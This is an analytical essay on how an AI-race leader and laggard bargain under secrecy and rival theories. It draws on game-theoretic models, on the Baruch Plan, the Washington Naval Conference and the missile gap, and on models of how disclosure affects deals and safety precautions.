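When a government or company talks about its lead, the rival is rarely its only audience. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Germany backed Austria's plans against Serbia. According to Fearon, he feared that the truth would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could have lost him support among Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. The British foreign secretary thought Berlin was cooperating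 with his proposals for mediation, so he may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis. Bethmann Hollweg hid Germany's position largely because of the German and British publics, but doing so also kept the two governments from learning about each other.

AI developers have more audiences than he did, and can give each a different impression of their lead. Anthropic's pitch deck predicted that nobody would catch up with the leading companies, which is what an investor would hope to hear. The cautious assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 5 would reassure a regulator. Both statements may be sincere, because the prediction is about an industry and the assessment is about a single model. But a Chinese analyst who read only the pitch deck would put the leader's chances much higher than one who read only the system card.

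OpenAI's report that its coding AI's share of research computing rose 100-fold may well be accurate, but it also advertises a product that OpenAI sells. Greg Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived could impress customers and investors, though it no longer affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Before the two companies dropped their AGI provision, such a claim could have had direct financial consequences, so an outsider would have had more reason to ask who benefited from it.

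Chinese developers and American officials address their claims about the lead to different audiences. DeepSeek's estimate that V4 Pro was two months behind helps it attract users. CAISI's estimate of eight months could support the view that export controls work, although CAISI chose its tests in advance, which limited its room to favour either answer. David Sacks's remark about how short the American lead was and the House committees' warning both support a case for urgency in the United States. In Beijing, the same statements are a reason to think that China has nearly caught up and can ask for more in a deal.

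A listener can correct for a bias if it knows whether the speaker is overstating or understating. If a company spoke only to investors, a rival that heard it claim a nine-month lead might subtract three months for boasting. But if the company is instead playing down its lead to avoid regulation, the rival should add three months. A rival that does not know which motive is stronger can only narrow the lead to between six and 12 months, even if the company has told the truth.

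Extra audiences can also make a claim more believable. One of several methods Fearon lists is for a leader to make an announcement that would hurt them politically at home if it proved false. A company may likewise be sued for giving investors false figures, so rivals can learn something from its reported spending on data centres. Such penalties work best for facts that somebody can later check, but a forecast that nobody will ever catch up is hard to prove false before the race is over.

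### Can rational parties agree to disagree?

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and each side showed the other everything it knew, they might still disagree on the leader's chances. Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might both be confident of winning. Emotion can distort their estimates, as when leaders believe that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts can study the same complicated situation and reach different conclusions. Or each side can know something that the other does not, which is the only one of the three reasons that sharing everything would be sure to remove.

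Fearon uses a strict definition of rationality, under which only private information can cause rational people to disagree. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. This argument assumes a common prior, meaning that the two would have held identical beliefs before either learned anything the other did not. If that assumption holds, sharing all their information would end the disagreement. Fearon attributes different conclusions from the same evidence to bounded rationality, a limit on people's ability to handle complexity, though he finds such disagreement entirely plausible.

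Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, go further and argue that rational parties should not fight out of mutual optimism even while they keep their secrets. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then agree to a contest in which the higher number wins, but each pays a small fee if it takes place. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

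Alice might want to play if she has rolled a 4, since that beats more numbers than it loses to. But Bob will not agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, Alice can at best tie and should decline. Bob reasons the same way, so anyone who agrees to play must have at least a 5. Then a 5 can at best tie, which leaves only a 6. Two players with a 6 would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so they never play.

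The general proof uses the same idea, averaging over all the situations in which both sides choose to fight. The two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares under a settlement. If fighting also causes losses, the two sides cannot both do better on average by fighting than by settling. Each side should therefore treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that its own chances are worse than it thought. By this argument, a laggard that sees a confident leader turn down a good offer should consider whether the leader has seen evidence in its laboratory that the laggard lacks.

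The result contradicts the example at the start of this section, where a rational laggard and a rational strong leader end up racing. The two differ because Fey and Ramsay assume that a conflict begins only if both sides choose to stand firm, and that either side can obtain a settlement instead. They make this assumption to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and do not claim that it holds in every crisis. Slantchev and Tarar object that it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war, and that it fixes the terms of peace regardless of what the parties do in the crisis.

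In Slantchev and Tarar's model, which has the same structure as the opening example, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. The laggard offers only 0.4 because it is sufficiently confident that the leader is weak, while the leader knows that it is strong. The laggard puts its own chance of winning at 0.3 and the leader puts its own at 0.9, which add up to 1.2. Either could prevent the race, the laggard by offering 0.8 or the leader by accepting 0.4, but neither has reason to.

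Once the leader has refused, the laggard would gladly offer 0.8, because it now knows that the leader is strong. But if the laggard always made a better offer after a refusal, weak leaders would refuse too, and the laggard could not tell them from strong ones. A refusal is informative only if it might end the talks.

Slantchev and Tarar's account fits an AI race better. A leader can keep training its models without the laggard's consent, and a laggard does not gain a share of control by giving up its own programme. If nobody signs an agreement, the race continues by default. The dice game is still relevant, because if private information were the only reason for the dispute, each side's open confidence should make the other less confident, and their estimates should move closer together over time. When two governments have known for years that they disagree and neither has changed its estimate,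 they probably distrust each other's statements, interpret the evidence differently, or both.

### When the parties hold different theories

Fey and Ramsay find that war from mutual optimism still cannot occur in their model even if leaders reason imperfectly by ignoring bad news or taking information at face value. They report that the same mathematics also applies to some parties without a common prior. But they identify minimum conditions for the result, without which optimistic wars become possible.

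Stubbornly held theories are a likely reason for talks to fail. Slantchev and Tarar describe a party that believes it is superior and that its opponent cannot see this. Nothing the opponent does will change its mind, and it may even be willing to fight to teach the opponent a lesson. A laggard that regards an intelligence explosion as a Silicon Valley fantasy would react like this to a confident leader. If the leader refused a good offer, the laggard would take this as a sign of how strongly the leader believes the fantasy, not as evidence of a secret breakthrough.

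It is hard to call such a laggard irrational. A common prior is a reasonable assumption about dice, because everyone knows how often each number comes up, but nobody has seen enough intelligence explosions to know how often six-month leads become permanent. People must start from analogies with earlier technologies, and they choose different ones. In METR's survey, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 more than twice the probability that the median superforecaster did. Some experts may have known things that the forecasters did not, but both groups had access to the same published research.

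The AI dispute mixes secrets with rival theories, and full sharing would affect them differently.

| Point in dispute | Secret or theory? | Likely effect of full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of unreleased models | Mostly secret | Settles most of it, except where developers misjudge their own models |
| Computing power on each side | Secret | Settles it |
| Safety work that each side plans to skip | Secret | Settles it until plans change |
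| Which tests best measure the lead | Theory | Little, since both sides can accept the scores and weight them differently |
| How much AI speeds up research today | Both | Narrows it, because developers could share internal records and experiments |
| Whether the speed-up will compound | Mostly theory | Little until more results arrive |
| Whether better AI brings control over rivals | Mostly theory, with some secret plans | Little, and sharing a plan may spoil it |
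| How likely a catastrophe is | Mostly theory | Some, if one side has seen alarming test results |

The two sides thus disagree about the size of the gap mostly because they keep secrets, and about how decisive it is mostly because they hold different theories. Suppose the leader believes it is 12 months ahead and sets m at 0.3, while the laggard believes the gap is 2 months and sets m at 0.1. Under the earlier formula, their estimates of their own chances add up to 0.42 more than 1. Suppose they then shared everything and agreed on the gap, but kept their values of m. The excess would fall to 0.22 if the gap proved to be 7 months, 0.20 if it proved to be 12, and 0.10 if it proved to be 2. With these values, sharing removes roughly half of the disagreement or more, but the two sides might still reach a deal only if racing would lose them a fifth of everything at stake.

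Developers could do more to measure how much AI speeds up research. The published estimates rest largely on surveys in which engineers judge their own productivity. A company could instead give some teams its best internal model and others an older one, and compare how long similar projects took. The results would give the company private evidence on a question that now looks purely theoretical. They would be weaker evidence about the following year, when the remaining human tasks might delay progress or AI might take them over.

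Plans for using AI against a rival raise the same difficulty that Japan faced in 1904. A leader that knew how to disable the laggard's data centres would have good reason to rate its chances of winning highly. If it explained the method, the laggard would repair the weakness, and the leader's chances would fall to what the laggard had believed they were. The two sides would then agree, but the leader would have lost its advantage, so it will probably keep the plan to itself.

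The disagreement might resolve over time, even if sharing information cannot resolve it. Fey and Ramsay list work by Smith and Stam among studies that develop a related idea, that countries keep fighting until their estimates of the outcome converge. An AI race would also produce evidence as it went on. If the leader's models improved no faster after another year of automated research, the leader would find it harder to defend its belief in compounding. But if they improved much faster, the laggard would learn of its mistake just when it had the least left to bargain with.

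Each side can also misstate how decisive it thinks a lead is. A leader that privately doubts its lead will matter still gains by seeming convinced, because a leader that expects to win can credibly refuse a small share. A laggard gains in the same way by seeming certain that leads never last. Test results would not reveal either pretence. The other side would have to see a government's internal forecasts to learn what it really expects, and governments have even less reason to share those than their benchmark scores.

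## What do past negotiations over a military lead show?

Governments have bargained over military leads before, and historians can now compare what each side said about the lead with what it believed. The closest precedent for a handoff of frontier AI is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to pass control of atomic energy to an international authority. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, no country had to give up control, and the lead was easy to measure. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union pretended to be ahead in long-range missiles when it was behind.

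### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

The United States developed the atomic bomb in a race with Germany, whose progress it misjudged. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. By August 1945 Germany had surrendered, and only the United States had the weapon.

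In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked a group of consultants to draft an American proposal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the group. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In their account, the consultants' plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have given an international authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and of every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would have spread its plants across several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would have transferred its plants in stages and its bombs last.

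President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to a history published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, Baruch made one major change: he insisted on specific penalties that no country could veto. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. He introduced the plan on 14 June as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.

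### Four years or twenty

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly on the bomb would last without a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, estimated the American lead in production facilities at three to ten years.

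| Estimate | Date of the estimate | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant: within 4 years | September 1944 | by 1948 |
| Interim Committee: 3 to 10 years | June 1945 | 1948 to 1955 |
| Groves: 20 years | from November 1945 | about 1965 |
| Actual first Soviet test | | August 1949 |

Groves relied heavily on control of uranium. He had tried to buy up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of output. He thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and no quick way to use it. He also thought little of Soviet industry, comparing it to an ox-cart and American industry to an automobile. But the Soviet Union obtained high-grade ore and could afford a bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of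 the Manhattan Project.

Groves's colleagues could not easily correct him. Secrecy rules prevented Bush and Conant from arguing their case freely, and Groves did not tell others about the uranium purchases his estimate relied on. The public trusted his estimate because he was likely to know the most secrets. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves.

In November 1945 the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) asked Groves how long he would need to build a bomb if he lost every installation and kept only his knowledge. He said about two years if nobody interfered, and perhaps five to ten if people did. His estimate that the Soviet Union would need 20 years therefore assumed that it lacked the knowledge, the ore or the industry, but Soviet spies were already supplying much of the knowledge.

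How much the United States would give up under the plan depended heavily on how long its monopoly would otherwise last. If the stages had taken five years, it would have given up its last bombs in 1951. By Groves's estimate, it would have lost 14 years of monopoly. Bush and Conant's estimate implied that the monopoly would have ended three years before then, so the plan would have eliminated a Soviet arsenal as well as the American one. Baruch and his advisers took a view close to Groves's. Zaidi and Dafoe report that they preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

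### What the two governments hid

The United States hid how few atomic bombs it had. It had about seven at the end of 1946. In January of that year, military planners who did not know the number had planned attacks on 17 Soviet cities that required 196. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true figure in 1947. The United States had therefore overestimated both how long its lead would last and how much it could do with it in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe list exposing the small stockpile among the risks of talks for the United States, since the Soviet Union would have had less reason to make concessions to a country with seven bombs.

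The Soviet Union hid its uranium reserves and the progress of its programme. It also knew a good deal about how the Americans had built their bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come from Britain to work on the Manhattan Project, passed information to the Soviets, and Stalin decided to copy the American process. Soviet intelligence also approached the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, reported on the approach to Stalin in 1945, according to the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994).

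Some of the help the Soviets received was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project. Groves supported publication to justify the expense and mark out what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet readers also noticed that the second edition left out a passage about an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, and may have inferred that the problem was important. It is less clear how many bombs Stalin thought the Americans had, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

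In August 1945 Stalin launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. He seems to have thought that the Soviet Union could soon catch up, or offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces. Washington expected a long monopoly of what some officials called "the winning weapon". The two sides therefore disagreed about the size of the gap and about how decisive it was, and both disagreements encouraged mutual optimism.

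Some Americans also doubted that the monopoly brought much influence. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a hard line on the bomb, but he came to support international control in late 1945 after the bomb failed to help him in negotiations with the Soviets. He now thought the lead was worth less, however long he expected it to last.

### The order of steps

Each government proposed a sequence in which the other would take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and facilities at the start, while the United States could have kept making bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have gained valuable information and then walked away, having lost little. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack.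 Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and each country's own laws would have set the penalties for cheating.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, criticised his own government's plan. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to make bombs through most of the process.

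The dispute over the lead made it harder to agree on the order of steps. Stopping in the summer of 1946 would have halted the Soviet programme about three years before its first bomb. Americans who believed Groves's estimate thought they were asking for much less, a pause in work that would not produce a bomb until 1965. No timetable could have looked fair to both sides while they disagreed about what the Soviet Union would be giving up.

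In December 1945 the State Department had tried to let later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. Baruch instead spent much of his effort on removing the veto. His critics, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, thought this hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

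### Would a better estimate have saved the plan?

The 1946 talks on international control of atomic weapons probably could not have produced a deal, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. The Wilson Center's collection of his cables from late that year shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. When the Americans complained that Soviet proposals said nothing about international control, Molotov suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. But a Soviet scientific adviser had already warned that their position looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification, so the change may have been meant mainly to make that position look better. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

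Distrust also turned Americans against the plan, including some who did not share Groves's confidence. Scientists had been warning the government since the war that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. Yet by the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer, like other early supporters of the plan, had decided that the Soviet Union could not be trusted, and he was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 and disputes over Iran and eastern Europe had caused much of this distrust.

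Zaidi and Dafoe think that solid evidence of Soviet progress towards a nuclear bomb could have prompted a war. Several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured using or threatening force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think overconfidence about the American lead may have weakened support for this idea. Many officials were so sure of a long monopoly that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

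The Soviet test of August 1949 settled the argument about how long the monopoly would last, but it did not revive the plan. The United States went on to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the two countries' arsenals grew from over 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 ten years later. This supports Zaidi and Dafoe's judgment that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, though the evidence is imperfect because the Cold War had made a deal much harder by 1949 than in 1946. The belief in a 20-year lead made the American terms harsher, but Stalin's aims, the problem of inspection and the distrust would have remained without it.

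### Ships that anyone could count

Unlike the Baruch Plan, the Washington Naval Conference succeeded. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and Japan accepted three tons for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so nobody could misjudge the size of a rival's fleet by a factor of five.

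The experts still argued about which ships to count. The Americans included ships under construction and concluded that Japan had about 60 percent of their strength, while the Japanese navy preferred a method that gave about 70. They also disagreed about whether one new battleship, the *Mutsu*, was finished and could therefore stay in service. Japan kept it, and in return the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones. The disagreement over how to measure the lead changed the terms by a few ships but did not prevent the treaty.

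Japan's main secret was the smallest share it would accept. Its delegates asked for 70 percent, but Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a small American codebreaking office, was reading their telegrams. A history by NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the United States learned from the telegrams that Japan would settle for less. The US Army says Yardley's team broke the Japanese code shortly before the conference and handled nearly 5,000 messages from the various delegations, while another NSA history says he solved it during the conference.

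This largely spared the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, the trade-off that Powell describes between making a generous offer and risking refusal. Hughes could hold out for 60 percent with little fear that Japan would walk away. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000. At 70 percent, Japan would have had 52,500 tons more, or about one and a half of the largest ships the treaty permitted.

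The codebreakers probably deserve less credit for the treaty than Yardley later claimed. Hughes had already proposed the lower ratio at the opening session, so the telegrams only helped him defend it. The NSA describes the intelligence as "of mixed importance" and says many of the bureau's records no longer exist. Japan also got a promise in return that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

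The parties' views of a building race mattered more. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, thought that Japan could not afford to compete with American shipyards. The American Congress was reluctant to pay for all the ships already on order. Because Japan expected to lose a race and the United States did not want to pay for one, there was a wide range of terms that both could accept. Secret intelligence then helped the United States get the better terms within that range.

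That may have made the treaty less durable, because a country finds it easier to abandon a bargain it thinks unfair. Many Japanese admirals hated the 60 percent ratio, and at the London conference of 1930 they insisted on 70 percent for heavy cruisers. A year later Yardley published a book about his work, and Japanese readers learned that the Americans had been reading their country's telegrams. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The admirals were angry before the book came out, so the revelation was at most a small part of the reason.

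### A lead that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then claimed to have far more missiles than he did. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say such things when the country had only a few missiles. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was what the Americans believed.

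He hoped to turn that belief into concessions. In November 1958 he had demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin within six months, and a reputation for nuclear strength made the demand more frightening. The bluff gave him another reason to refuse inspections, since inspectors would have seen how few missiles he had.

American intelligence could not disprove Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles for several years. In 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 flights that showed no large deployment, but the flights had covered only part of the country and he was unwilling to reveal them. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. After he took office, he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes.

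The estimates fell sharply in 1961, when satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union. In June the main American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September it had dropped to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about half a dozen or fewer. The United States kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 Polaris submarines. Khrushchev's boasts were one reason, because they made the programme easy to defend, but the armed services and Congress also wanted missiles.

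On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the new assessment public in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. He listed about 600 American heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He gave no Soviet numbers and did not mention satellites, but he said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

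Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in the spring of 1962, about seven months after the speech. The plan called for 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, analysts at the RAND Corporation, argued in the 1960s that he wanted a quick way to repair the balance after his deception had failed. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later argued that American displays of superiority had helped to provoke him.

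Khrushchev himself said his main reason was to defend Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of the island in April 1961, and he expected another. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. He had always known how few missiles he had, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so.

That still mattered, because Khrushchev had relied partly on a bluff to make up for missiles he did not have, and the bluff no longer worked. But American silence probably would not have preserved it for long, as Khrushchev would have noticed that American leaders were no longer frightened. He had already withdrawn his latest deadline on Berlin on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The speech probably added to the pressure to find a substitute for the missiles he lacked, and the threat to Cuba explains why he looked for one there.

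### What carries over to AI

In 1946 the United States expected its lead to last about five times as long as it did, while in the late 1950s many of its officials thought it was behind when it was ahead. Under the simple bargaining formula, a leader that underestimates its lead should settle for less. The missile gap had a different result because the United States could respond to its fears by building more weapons. A Chinese laboratory that exaggerated its hidden progress might likewise prompt a larger American programme instead of a better offer.

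Agreements also did not follow soon after these mistakes came to light. The first limits on Soviet and American long-range missiles came in 1972, eleven years after the missile gap proved to be a mistake. By then each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and the two forces were roughly equal. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equality might also have helped in 1946, because both countries could have made similar concessions at the same time. The naval powers reached an agreement without equality, but they had an accurate count of their fleets and did not have to hand them over to anyone.

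AI software is much harder to count than ships or missile launchers. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which models it runs or how capable they are. Disarmament is also harder to confirm. The naval powers could watch one another scrap a battleship, but a laboratory could hand its best model to an international authority and keep a copy on a few disks. Chips are physical objects, like battleships, which is one reason the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies so much on tracking them. But two countries with equal numbers of chips may have very different models.

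The lead could also change during the talks. The Washington conference lasted 12 weeks, and no country could build a battleship in that time. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed after six months, which was short even compared with the four-year American nuclear monopoly. Current estimates put the American lead in AI at about three to nine months, so negotiations as long as those over the Baruch Plan could outlast it. If negotiators spent that long agreeing on the size of the lead, their estimate would be out of date by the time they finished.

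The disagreement over AI could be proportionally as wide as the one over the bomb. Groves's estimate was five times Bush and Conant's, and the illustrative estimates of 12 months and 2 months used earlier differ by a factor of six. Because many outsiders now test released models and publish the results, a single official would find it harder than Groves did to impose a wrong estimate on a whole government. A company could still do something similar with models that only its own staff have seen.

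Governments controlled the bombs, battleships and missiles in past negotiations, but private companies build most frontier AI. An American president who wanted to offer a handoff would first need those companies to give up products that earn money, whereas atomic energy had little proven commercial value in 1946. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what the bomb did. There has been no equally clear demonstration for AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe its accident risks as subtler and more dependent on theory.

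Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that weakens the comparison with 1972. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. By contrast, once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so the superpowers could accept a rough balance. Two countries with equal AI might have less reason to stop than two with equal arsenals, since the next advance could still put one of them ahead.

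## Would credible disclosure make a deal easier or harder?

Suppose the leader gave the laggard credible evidence of its own strength. If both sides had been overconfident, a deal would usually become easier, because at least one would lower its estimate of its own chances. If they had instead agreed that the outcome was uncertain, a deal could become harder, because each would have wanted insurance against losing, and the evidence would remove some of the uncertainty that made insurance possible.

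Forethought's model can illustrate both disclosure making a deal easier and disclosure making it harder. In the model, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both sides are averse to risk, and a side that puts its chance of winning at p will accept a deal only if it gets at least 10^(4p) units.

### When evidence ends a disagreement

Suppose the leader puts its chance at 0.95 and the laggard puts its own at 0.90. The leader wants at least 10^3.8 (about 6,310) units, and the laggard wants at least 10^3.6 (about 3,981). Together they want at least about 10,291 units, so no deal can satisfy both.

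If evidence convinces both sides that the leader's chance is 0.90, the leader wants at least 3,981 units and the laggard only about 2.5, so any share for the leader from about 40 percent to nearly everything suits both. Evidence in the laggard's favour would also make a deal possible, on terms that favoured the laggard. The two sides don't have to agree fully. If the evidence lowered the laggard's estimate of its own chance from 0.90 to 0.89 and left the leader's at 0.95, the two demands would just fit, with about 60 units to spare.

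Evidence about the gap can also prevent a deal if the sides disagree about how decisive a lead is. In the earlier example, where the leader set m at 0.3 per month and the laggard set it at 0.1, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.05 if they agree the gap is one month and 1.23 if they agree it is eight. If each side cares only about its expected share and racing would reduce their combined payoff by 0.2 of the stake, they can reach a deal at one month but not at eight. Inspectors who convinced both sides that the gap was eight months would therefore prevent a deal.

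### When evidence ends an uncertainty

Even if the two sides already agree on the odds, new evidence can change their shared estimate. The table shows how this affects the surplus left after both sides' minimum demands are met.

| Agreed chance that the leader wins | Leader's share in an acceptable deal | Surplus in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% to 99% | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 40% to nearly 100% | 6,016 |
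| 0.99 | 91% to nearly 100% | 879 |

At 0.99 a deal is still possible, but it would be easy to prevent. If monitoring the deal used up 1,000 units, there would be nothing left to gain, while at 0.90 about 5,000 units would remain.

Evidence can also increase the surplus by moving the odds closer to even, but Forethought shows that the surplus shrinks on average. Suppose the agreed chance is 0.90, and a planned inspection is equally likely to move it to 0.99 or 0.81. The possible moves must balance, because if the sides expected the evidence to favour the leader on average, they would already have raised their estimate. Moving to 0.99 would cut the surplus by about 5,140 units, while moving to 0.81 would add only 2,240. The average surplus after the inspection is therefore about 4,570 units, down from 6,016. This happens because the surplus is a concave function of the chance, so any spread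 around the current estimate lowers the average surplus.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer asked how much a community of similar people should pay an outsider to tell them all at the same time which future would occur. His answer, quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was that they should pay nothing. Forethought compares the problem to insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract before a strike, but not after one.

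Both sides can lose a lot by waiting for evidence before they make a deal. At even odds, an immediate equal split gives each side 5,000 units. Suppose they instead wait for evidence that will raise one side's chance to 0.99, and then divide the surplus equally. The stronger side will get about 9,560 units and the weaker about 440. Before they see the evidence, waiting is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 2,050 units. If the evidence can only raise one side's chance to 0.90, waiting is worth about 4,590 units to each, so weaker evidence does much less harm.

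Forethought finds that the side with the worse odds has more reason to settle early, while the stronger side may prefer to hold out. In the inspection example, an immediate deal that splits the surplus equally gives the leader 6,989 units and the laggard 3,011. Waiting for the inspection is worth about 7,490 units to the leader and 1,350 to the laggard. If the laggard gave the leader an extra 1,000 units to sign at once, both would do better than by waiting. A laggard that already accepts the leader's estimate should therefore be wary of asking for more proof.

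This argument against disclosure depends on risk aversion. If both sides care only about their expected shares, the bargaining range is equally wide whatever odds they agree on, so evidence changes the terms without reducing the joint gain. If only the laggard is risk-averse, the joint gain starts smaller but still falls, from about 4,900 units at even odds to 997 at 0.90 and 99 at 0.99.

The same risk aversion lets a deal survive much more disagreement, so very cautious parties have little need for disclosure and much to lose from it. Disclosure is more useful to parties that care only about expected shares, because even moderate overconfidence can block their deal and they have no insurance to lose. It would therefore help to know how risk-averse each side is before the leader opens its laboratories.

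These calculations leave out that a laggard could also use the information to protect itself. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, weighs the damage public information does to insurance markets against the help it gives people in protecting themselves. A laggard that learned it was far behind could strengthen the defences of its data centres or expand its nuclear forces. If these preparations worked, losing the race would be less disastrous, so the laggard would need a deal less.

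### What public knowledge does to safety

If no deal follows, disclosure can also change how dangerous the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than taking fewer precautions does. Enmity (e) runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

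For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Public knowledge doubles the risk in one row and reduces it in another. When both teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. The leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because if it were any more careful, its rival could gain by taking greater risks to overtake it. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the team take every precaution.

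When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As capability becomes more important (higher μ), races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, and close races are the dangerous ones when capabilities are public. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when μ is high, though it can be safer when both μ and the enmity between teams are low.

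Public knowledge is more dangerous when there are more competitors. With e at 1 and μ at 3, the risk rises from 30 percent with two teams to 54 percent with five. Disclosure among several American companies could therefore be riskier than disclosure between two national programmes, although the companies may feel less enmity towards one another.

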